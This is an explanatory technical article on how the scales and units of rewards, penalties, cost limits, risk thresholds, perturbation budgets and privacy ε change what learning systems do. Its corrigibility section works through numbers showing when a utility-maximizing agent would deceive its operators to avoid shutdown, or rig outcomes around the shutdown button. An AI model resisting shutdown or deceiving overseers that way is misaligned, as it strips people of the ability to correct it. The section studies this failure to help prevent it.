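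The other four are warning signs: the reward function omits something that matters, counts something twice, was chosen by trial and error, or was published without the details needed to interpret it. Thirteen of the 19 papers used rewards that gave the agent hints about how to drive. Eight groups of authors described how they chose their rewards, and all eight adjusted them by trial and error until the trained agent behaved acceptably.

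### The indifference point

The check on risk tolerance recovers the exchange rate from the reward function as a whole. It compares three trips: one that ends in a crash halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that arrives safely. People rank them in that order, from worst to best. If the reward function does too, there is some probability of arriving safely, $p$, at which driving and staying parked have the same average reward:

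$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{safe}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. In one of the 10 papers, a car learning to cross intersections received −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A safe crossing then earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit earns −1. Solving the equation gives $p$ = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash.

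For each collision, the car drives $p/(1-p)$ = 5.06 full crossings and half of another, or 5.56 × 20 = 111 metres. Under this reward function, a car should drive if it crashes every 120 metres but stay parked if it crashes every 100 metres.

The table gives the totals for six of the reward functions.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Distance per collision at the indifference point |
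|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |
| Using a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| Driving in town (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
| Driving in town (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Driving on a highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | None |

(For the crash in the crowd, the appendix prints −515.71. The reward function as the paper defines it gives about −2,342, and that total leads to the published 1.02 km.)

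Nine of the 10 reward functions allowed this analysis. Seven of the nine have no indifference point, because the collision penalty is too small to cancel the reward for the first half of the drive, so a trip that is certain to end in a crash earns more than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision, would give a higher reward for driving than for staying parked to a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. The comparison is rough, since a simulator also counts bumps that nobody would report to the police, but that can hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

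The check depends on details that many papers leave out. The intersection paper also covers crossings with a blocked view, where the time limit is 60 seconds. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, a waiting car earns −3, and the indifference point falls from 111 metres to 47. With a limit of more than 202 seconds, crashing would score higher than waiting. The collision penalty is −10 in every case, so a reader couldn't work out the exchange rate from the penalty alone.

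The check also needs a safe default to compare with and a human standard of acceptable risk. Stopping on a highway is dangerous, so for the highway task the team compared driving with never sending the car out. One of the seven failures involved a racing game, to which the standards of real roads don't apply. The team excluded one of the 10 papers because collisions seemed to be impossible in its task. The team also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Knox calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a reward 23 seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value. The exchange rate during training can therefore differ from the one the check produces.

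Designers do have a reason to keep penalties low, because an unskilled agent that faces a realistic penalty for crashing may learn never to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The penalty used early in training can then differ from the one that reflects the designer's intended trade-off, whereas most of the papers used a single number for both.

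### Putting everything in one unit

If all the terms of a reward were in the same unit, they would need no weights. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, so that the reward for a trip would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects. Some of the prices this requires already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This is a price for small changes in risk, so a manoeuvre that lowers the chance of a death by one in a million would be worth $11.60.

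Knox's later, less ambitious advice is that designers should choose rewards whose total means something on its own. If each step until the goal earns −1, the total is the negative of the time taken. If a win earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average is the probability of winning. When several outcomes matter, the designer should adjust the weights until the reward function ranks gambles as people do. Suppose a safe trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing then has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked, though few people would accept that risk. For staying parked to score higher, the crash penalty must be more than 90, or more than 9,990 if the chance of crashing is 1 in 1,000.

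In a study that Knox describes, experts in reinforcement learning wrote reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water. 83% of them ranked the agent's possible states by desirability and assigned numbers in that order. One expert assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The order is sensible, but the agent adds these numbers up over time, so their sizes matter too. In effect, the experts made ordinal judgements and the agent used them as measurements on a ratio scale. When the food and water were far apart, 53% of the experts had written reward functions for which the policy that earned the most reward did the task badly.

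One objection to a common unit is that some harms have no price. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, agree that rewards work best in a consistent unit such as time, money or energy, but they doubt that anyone can put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Knox and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with traffic offences, where the penalties include fines, hours in court and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another.

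Sometimes no penalty, however large, produces the behaviour the designer wants. Littman and colleagues imagine a robot that should reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. One route always passes through a bad state for one step. The other usually avoids bad states, but with probability 0.3 the robot slips into one and stays there forever. The second route is better because the first never succeeds. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.8, and each step in a bad state incurs a penalty of $r$. Being stuck forever then incurs a total penalty of $r/(1-0.8)=5r$, so the second route has an average penalty of 0.3 × 5$r$ = 1.5$r$, against $r$ for the first. Raising $r$ therefore makes the second route score even worse relative to the first. With a slip probability of 0.1, the second route's average penalty is 0.5$r$, and any $r$ above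 0.16 makes it score higher than the first.

Part of the problem is that the penalty $r$ applies per step. If it applies once per incident instead, the second route's average penalty falls to 0.3$r$, and any $r$ above about 0.34 gives the right choice. The reward then has to depend on whether the robot has already been in a bad state, which is how Littman and colleagues solve the problem.

The objection to setting an exchange rate between harms and progress is harder to answer when the harms are serious. As long as a harm stays in the sum, any finite weight on it implies an exchange rate, even if nobody states one. Someone who believes that no amount of progress can justify a death has to take deaths out of the sum, for example by putting a hard limit on them.

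### Scaling a penalty for side effects

Nobody can list every side effect in advance and assign each a penalty. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method meant to avoid this, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It gives an agent auxiliary goals besides its task and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, so even randomly chosen goals can discourage the agent from breaking things.

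Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing that goal, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scaling term they call SCALE. The auxiliary rewards have arbitrary units, so the raw penalty does too. Dividing by SCALE expresses the penalty as a proportion of what the agent could still achieve after doing nothing.

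Suppose an agent could earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 30 on another after doing nothing, but 4 and 33 after pushing a crate into a corner. The penalty is 6 + 3 = 9, SCALE is 10 + 30 = 40, and the ratio is 0.225. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the paper's default, pushing the crate lowers the agent's reward by 0.15 points. If both auxiliary goals were measured in hundredths of the original unit, the penalty would be 900 and SCALE would be 4,000, so the reduction would still be 0.15. Without SCALE, the reduction would be 6 points in the original unit and 603 in hundredths, when completing the task might earn 1.

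Dividing by SCALE protects against a change of unit only if the change affects all the auxiliary goals alike. Putting just the first goal in hundredths makes the ratio 603/1,030, or 0.585. Moving the zero point of the rewards also changes the ratio. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to each $Q_i$. The penalty is still 9, but SCALE rises to 540 and the ratio drops to 0.017, so pushing the crate would barely reduce the agent's reward. Turner and colleagues prove that such shifts don't affect their method when SCALE is the penalty for some mild reference action, because the added constant then cancels by subtraction.

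With SCALE, $\lambda$ is measured in points of task reward and sets the penalty for losing everything the agent could otherwise achieve. In the paper's experiments, a simulated agent moves around a small grid and usually earns 1 for reaching a goal. Reaching it ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. This makes the ratio exactly 1, and finishing earns $1-\lambda$. The agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1. With a small $\lambda$, it began to cause side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved.

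Rescaling the task reward has the same effects. Turner and colleagues show that a designer who multiplies the task reward by a constant must multiply $\lambda$ by the same constant. If the reward for reaching the goal is 100 and $\lambda$ stays at 0.67, the penalty for a side effect is at most a tiny part of the reward unless the side effect greatly enlarges the agent's options. If the reward is 0.5, reaching the goal yields a net −0.17 and the agent avoids it.

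The paper suggests lowering $\lambda$ until the agent becomes useful, so that any errors are on the side of caution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts $\lambda$ while the system is running and gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This rate is much easier for a designer to interpret than $\lambda$.

### Combining a task with a shutdown button

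Relative scale matters even more when one term rewards the agent for letting people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximizes expected utility. Its utility comes from its task unless somebody presses its shutdown button, in which case it gets one fixed value for shutting down and a lower one for refusing.

Like any other utility, the shutdown utility has no meaningful scale on its own. But combining it with the task utility lets the agent compare the two cases and try to bring about the better one. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will use resources to stop people from pressing the button if the value of shutting down is too low, and to get the button pressed if that value is too high.

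Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 point of task value to lower that chance to 10%, perhaps by deceiving its operators. If shutting down is worth 5, expected utility is 7.5 without deception (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) and 8.6 with it (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5), so the agent deceives its operators. The two options are equal when shutting down is worth 7.75. If the agent can also give up 1 point of task value to raise the chance of shutdown to 90%, it will do so when shutting down is worth more than 10.25.

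The agent does neither when the reward for shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25. A reward of 10 is in this safe range only while the task utility is measured in the same unit. If someone converts the task utility from dollars to cents, the safe range becomes 775 to 1,025, and an agent that still gets 10 for shutting down has a strong reason to resist. The safe range also narrows when the agent loses fewer points for manipulation. If it loses 0.1 points instead of 1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025.

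Soares and colleagues point out that setting the value of shutting down equal to the value of the task is only a temporary remedy, because the expected value of the task changes as the agent works. The agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown after winning the lottery, for example, and a reason to seek it after a setback.

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique continually restores the balance by adding a correction to the shutdown utility. The correction equals the expected utility if nobody presses the button minus the expected shutdown utility if somebody does. This removes the dependence on scale, but other problems remain. The agent won't make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure that machines it builds can be shut down, because the correction makes up for any shutdown utility it loses.

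The agent also has a reason to "manage the news" by tying the shutdown button to bad outcomes. Suppose heads on a coin toss is worth 10 and tails is worth 0, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction then makes shutdown worth 10 as well, which raises the expected utility to 10. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the paper's results follow from ordinary expected utility maximization and not from anything peculiar to shutdown. Expected utility maximization also led the driving agents to prefer a crash to staying parked.

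### Training language models on several rewards

Developers of language models now often combine several rewards, for example for a correct answer, the right format and a reasonable length. Giving each reward a weight of 1 doesn't make them count equally if their ranges differ. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained models to ask a clarifying question when a question about an image was ambiguous, using the sum of five rewards, each with a weight of 1. A clarifying question received 0.5 if it was in the right format and −0.5 otherwise, a difference of 1.0. It received another 0.5 if it resolved the ambiguity and −0.3 otherwise, a difference of 0.8. Format therefore counted for more than resolving the ambiguity, which readers can't tell from the weights alone. This may have been deliberate, since the researchers had tested different coefficients.

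A reward affects training only when it varies, so its range alone does not determine its influence. If all of a model's attempts have the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and has no effect. When developers apply GRPO to a sum of rewards, normalizing the sum within each group does not change the rewards' relative sizes. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that the rewards that vary most can then dominate, even if the designer gave the others substantial weight.

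*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately within a group of answers and then adds the results. Finally, it rescales the whole batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Suppose a model writes four answers. Each gets a correctness score from −3 to 3, as in one of the paper's experiments, and a format reward of 0 or 1.

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | GRPO on the total | GDPO before the final step |
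|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, badly formatted | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Right, well formatted | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

GRPO counts correctness six times as much as format, while GDPO counts them equally, so a right answer in the wrong format scores no better than a wrong answer in the right format. This is an improvement if correctness was given a range of −3 to 3 only by an accident of how the scores were calculated. If the designer chose that range to make correctness more important, they have to restore the difference under GDPO by adding a weight.

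The paper presents GDPO's benefit differently, as keeping information that GRPO loses. When two answers are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, GRPO converts totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) to the same values, (−0.71, 0.71), although the answers differ on one reward in the first case and on both in the second. GDPO gives (−0.71, 0.71) and (−1.41, 1.41). In another of the paper's examples, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so their totals are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them. With equal weights, GDPO gets none either, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues state that it would.

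GDPO did better in most of the experiments. The table shows results for using software tools and for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the models also received a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tools | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tools | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
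| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The figures for tools are averages over five training runs. On some easier mathematics tests, GRPO was slightly ahead, by 94.1% to 93.9% in one case. Other groups have since adopted GDPO. For example, *APE* (2026) uses it for models that rewrite prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for search agents.

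Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy with tools, close to standard GRPO, but none of the answers had the correct format. This is probably because, when a group's answers are all equally correct, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies their differences in format. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the large differences in correctness elsewhere in the batch.

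Separate normalization doesn't give the designer a fixed exchange rate either. Each reward is now measured in units of its standard deviation within a group, which changes from one question to the next. The gap between keeping a rule and breaking it is 1.9 normalized points if 8 of 16 answers break it but 4 points if only one does, so the same violation carries about twice the penalty when it is rare.

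A weight may also not have the effect its size suggests. Liu and colleagues kept the weight for correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight for length. Cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. In a similar run with the smaller model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps.

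Changing the reward function worked better than changing the weight. When an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, up from 53.1%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this new reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of answers over the limit, as a designer would expect.

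## Limits on cost, risk, perturbation and privacy loss

A designer who caps a harm separately doesn't need to choose an exchange rate between harm and progress, which helps because workable penalty weights can be hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Their method adjusts the weight automatically to meet a cap. But the cap is also a number that can't be interpreted without its denominator or, for changes to an image, the scale of the input.

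### Cost limits in reinforcement learning

Researchers call a reinforcement-learning problem with such a cap a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and $d$ is the limit on the total cost. Achiam and colleagues look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t\right]\le d$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a constraint as a combination of a cost function, a discount factor and a limit, but people often quote only the limit.

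One widely used cost limit is 25 per episode. It goes back to 2019, when *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym. A robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and each step on which it does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone, has a cost of 1. Safety Gym sets no limit, because Ray and colleagues regard that as the designer's choice, but they used 25 in all their experiments. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and they count every step equally, so a limit of 25 allows an average cost of 0.025 per step, or one unsafe step in 40.

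Suppose someone takes the same 25 to be a discounted total with $\gamma=0.99$. The weights of the 1,000 steps now add up to only about 100:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^{t}=\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\approx 100$$

A robot that misbehaves at a steady rate can therefore be unsafe on a quarter of its steps, or 250 per episode, which is ten times Safety Gym's limit of 25. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts an allowed rate per step into a discounted limit by multiplying it by $(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$, where $N$ is the number of steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a rate of 0.1 gives the paper's own limit of 10, and Safety Gym's limit would become 2.5.

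Some limits have no effect when they are applied to a discounted total instead of a count. "At most 100 unsafe steps in 1,000" restricts a policy, but with costs of 0 or 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so a limit of 100 on that total excludes nothing.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* points out that the conversion assumes costs arrive evenly. A robot that is safe for 500 steps and then unsafe for the remaining 500 has an undiscounted cost of 500, 20 times the limit, but a discounted cost of 0.65. A discounted limit therefore barely restricts what the robot does late in the episode, and no conversion factor can fix this.

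The gap between the two readings also depends on episode length. Achiam and colleagues define their limits on discounted totals, with $\gamma=0.995$. The table converts their five limits, assuming a steady rate of violations.

| Task | Steps per episode | Limit | Violations per episode that the discounted limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Point-Circle | up to 65 | 5 | 5.8 |
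| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 27 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

Over 15 steps the choice of reading hardly matters, but over 1,000 it changes the allowance fivefold. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers, so a reader might expect the limit of 10 from 2017 to be stricter than the limit of 25 from 2019. By this conversion it is twice as loose, since the episodes in Humanoid-Circle and Safety Gym have the same length. (The comparison is not exact. In every task but Point-Gather, the 2017 experiments added to each step's cost a term for the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon, so the limit allowed somewhat fewer actual violations.)

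Current benchmarks mix discounted and undiscounted readings of a cost limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, defines cost as a discounted total and reports its comparison of algorithms for a limit of 25. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) also write the constraint with a discounted total. However, they estimate that total by measuring the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, and they call a policy safe if the measured cost is below 25.

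This mismatch makes the test stricter than the formula. Costs are never negative, so the discounted total can't be larger than the undiscounted one, and any policy that passes the test also has a discounted cost below 25. Some policies that fail the test would also meet the discounted limit. In the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, the cautious method PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 96% of tasks, while P3O, which most often earned the highest reward among the safe methods, was safe on 71%. The gap might well shrink if they tested the discounted cost, as the formula specifies.

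Whether a limit applies to discounted or undiscounted costs can decide which algorithms meet it. *SaFormer* (2023) tested a method that learns from recorded behaviour. With discounted costs, the method performed about as well as the best existing methods. With undiscounted costs and a limit of 4,300, it still performed well, but all the existing methods exceeded the limit.

Other papers state limits per step. *IPO* (2019) uses the same symbol for limits on discounted totals and limits on per-step averages. *Safe CoR* (2024) gives the limit for Safety Gym's goal task as 0.025, apparently the usual 25 per episode divided by 1,000 steps. Mistaking that for a total would make the limit a thousand times too strict, allowing only one unsafe step every 40 episodes.

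Ray and colleagues also report the average cost per step over all of training, because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage before it has learned anything. Their target is again 0.025. Over the 10 million steps for which they trained their simpler robots, this target allows 250,000 unsafe steps, while the limit for the finished policy is 25 per episode.

Faster simulators have created another way to get the denominator wrong. Programs now run thousands of simulations at once and update the policy after a short stretch of each, often before any episode has ended. If each step costs at most 1, a stretch of 20 steps would pass a per-episode limit of 25 however dangerous the robot was. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* avoids this by starting groups of simulations at different points in the episode. It averages the cost within each group, then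 adds the averages to estimate the cost of a full episode.

Even when everyone agrees on the denominator, an average total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An average of 25 could mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual limit treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike, and propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. Ray and colleagues mention other kinds of constraint, including a cap on the probability that the total exceeds some value and a cap on the expected cost in each state, so a limit of 0.1 could belong to any of them if the kind of constraint isn't stated.

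Only a limit of zero avoids these ambiguities. If costs can't be negative, an expected total of zero means that the robot is essentially never unsafe, whether one discounts, averages or adds the costs. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for zero for a different reason, which is that positive limits such as 25 mix up what the designer wants with a setting that makes an algorithm train well. Its argument applies to tasks in which any violation is unacceptable, but many real tasks can tolerate some violations.

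### Risk per step, per year and per model

A risk limit caps the probability of a harm instead of its amount. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

To keep the risk for the whole episode at 0.1%, the designer would have to reduce the risk per step to about one in a million.

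If failures at different steps are not independent, the probability of failure per step barely limits the probability that an episode contains a failure. In each row of the table below, a randomly chosen step has a 0.1% chance of failure, and an episode of 1,000 steps has one failure on average.

| Pattern of failures | Chance of at least one failure in an episode |
|---|---|
| One episode in 1,000 fails at every step | 0.1% |
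| One episode in ten has a 1% risk at each step, and the rest have none | 10% |
| Every step has an independent 0.1% risk | 63% |
| Every episode has exactly one failure, at a random step | 100% |

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI systems. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a request that confuses one copy will probably confuse the others, and a model that goes wrong early in a task may build on its mistake. Failures then cluster. For a given risk per step, clustering makes a failure-free episode more likely, but episodes that do have failures have more of them. The 63% figure is still correct if 0.1% is the chance of failing at each step given that nothing has gone wrong so far, rather than the average failure rate across all steps.

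Discounting gives another way to define a risk limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) limits the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state, but defines that probability as a weighted average over episodes of different lengths, with weights set by the discount factor. If the agent has an independent 0.1% risk at each step, this average is about 9% with $\gamma=0.99$. The same agent's risk can therefore be given as 0.1% per step, 9% with discounting, or 63% over 1,000 steps.

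Older industries specify the unit of exposure in their risk limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

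The aviation limit is numerically at least a thousand times smaller than the nuclear figures, but it applies per hour rather than per year. An aircraft that flew all year round would spend 8,760 hours in the air, so its limit would be about 9 in a million per year, which is between the two nuclear figures. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, the limit comes to one such failure every 20 years. The aviation limit also concerns the failure of a machine, while the nuclear limit concerns a person's death.

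Frontier AI has few comparable numerical limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. These thresholds trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. A comparison of AI risk limits per year, per model and per deployment is therefore mostly hypothetical.

Suppose a regulator caps the risk of some disaster at 1 in 10,000. A developer releases five models a year and puts each into 20 products. If the cap applies to the developer per year, the year's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. If it applies to each model, the total for the year's models can reach about 1 in 2,000. If it applies to each of the 100 deployments, the total can reach about 1 in 100. With ten such developers, a per-deployment cap allows a total of nearly 1 in 10. A per-model cap also does not specify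 how long the model stays in use, and "deployment" could mean a product, a customer or a single running copy.

Many developers now refer to marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes their use of different baselines, which makes the scale's zero point ambiguous. Suppose people with a search engine have a 2% chance per year of carrying out some attack, last year's model raised this to 2.9%, and a new model raises it to 3%. The new model's marginal risk is 1 percentage point compared with the search engine and 0.1 percentage points compared with its predecessor. (The 1-point rise could also be described as a 50% increase.) A company that always compares a model with the previous one could stay below a small limit every time while the total risk kept growing.

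### Perturbation limits in robustness tests

An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Evaluators test for this weakness with a program that searches for the most damaging change within a size limit, ε. They usually report robust accuracy, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every change no larger than ε.

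A common perturbation budget is 8/255. Image files usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget is meant to let each value change by up to 8. But programs rescale images before passing them to the model, and the same number then allows a different change in brightness.

| Scale of the values that the attack alters | Change that ε = 8/255 allows, in brightness levels |
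|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 4 |
| Standardized, with a standard deviation of 0.25 | 2 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.03 |

Standardizing means subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, both measured on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The subtraction doesn't affect differences, so a change of $\delta$ in a pixel becomes $\delta/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$, a perturbation limit of 8/255 on the original pixels becomes 32/255 on the standardized ones. An evaluator who forgets the conversion and applies 8/255 to standardized pixels is testing the model at only 2/255 on the original scale, so the model will usually look more robust than it is.

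*DRIFT* (2025) reports that a classifier using the paper's defence had a robust accuracy of 68.25% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 76.13% at 2/255. Mistaking the second figure for the first would hide about a quarter of the errors at 8/255. The attacker did not know about the defence, so the paper treats both figures as upper bounds. The gap could be quite different under a stronger attack or for another model.

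There seems to be no well-documented case of a published evaluation that made exactly this mistake, but this is only weak evidence that it is rare, because the mistake is hard to notice. The factor of four is close to the factor of 4.45 that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, and an accuracy of 76% instead of 68% looks like a good defence rather than an error. Using 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 255 would be easier to notice, because the attack would do almost nothing.

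*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests classifiers of financial images, handles the units correctly. It defines the budget on raw pixels from 0 to 1. When the model takes standardized inputs, it converts both the budget and the step size, which is how far the attack moves at each stage of its search. If an evaluator converted only the budget, the attack might run out of steps before using all of it, and the model would again look too robust. Many datasets have a slightly different standard deviation for each colour, so the converted budget may be three numbers instead of one.

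A value of ε is also incomplete without a rule for measuring the size of a change. The examples so far use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *DRIFT*, accuracy was 76.71% under an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 76.13% under one with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 (about 0.008), although the first budget is numerically about 64 times the second.

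No fixed factor converts between the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, because the $\ell_2$ norm grows with the number of values changed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 12.2, while changing a single value by the same amount gives 0.03.

*Adversarial Frontiers* recommends reporting accuracy as a curve over all perturbation budgets instead of at a single one. This would also limit the damage from a mistake in scale. If readers learned that the real budgets were a quarter of the stated ones, they could find the accuracy for a real budget of 8/255 at the point marked 32/255.

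### The ε of differential privacy

Privacy researchers use the same Greek letter for something else. Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one piece of data. Let $M$ be a randomized training program, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra piece. The program is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

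$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving it aside, no outcome can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the piece as without it.

With ε = 2, that ratio is 7.4. Someone who thinks a text is as likely as not to have been in the training data can become at most 88% sure by studying the model. Because ε is a logarithm, doubling it to 4 squares the ratio, to 55, and the same person can become up to 98% sure.

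The definition does not specify what counts as a piece of data. It may be a record (such as one hospital visit), a sequence (a fixed-length block of text), or everything one user contributed. An ε of 2 per visit protects a patient with 30 visits much less than an ε of 2 per patient.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in 2025, has a privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Google gives ε as at most 2 and δ as at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. The guarantee therefore fully covers a short letter that occurs once in the data, along with whatever else shares its sequence, but does not cover a long memoir as a whole.

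The definition implies a weaker guarantee for someone whose data appear in $k$ sequences. Removing those sequences from the dataset one at a time can multiply the probabilities by another $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step. The person's guarantee therefore has $k\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows by a factor of $1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$.

| Sequences with the person's data | ε for the person | Largest ratio of probabilities | δ for the person |
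|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | Above 1 |

Once δ exceeds 1, every program satisfies the inequality, so it no longer guarantees any privacy. Thirteen sequences hold about 13,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words, which a regular blogger might write in a month. These are worst cases that follow from the definition alone. A closer analysis of how the model was trained could yield a stronger guarantee, and a weak guarantee doesn't show that the model has memorized anything.

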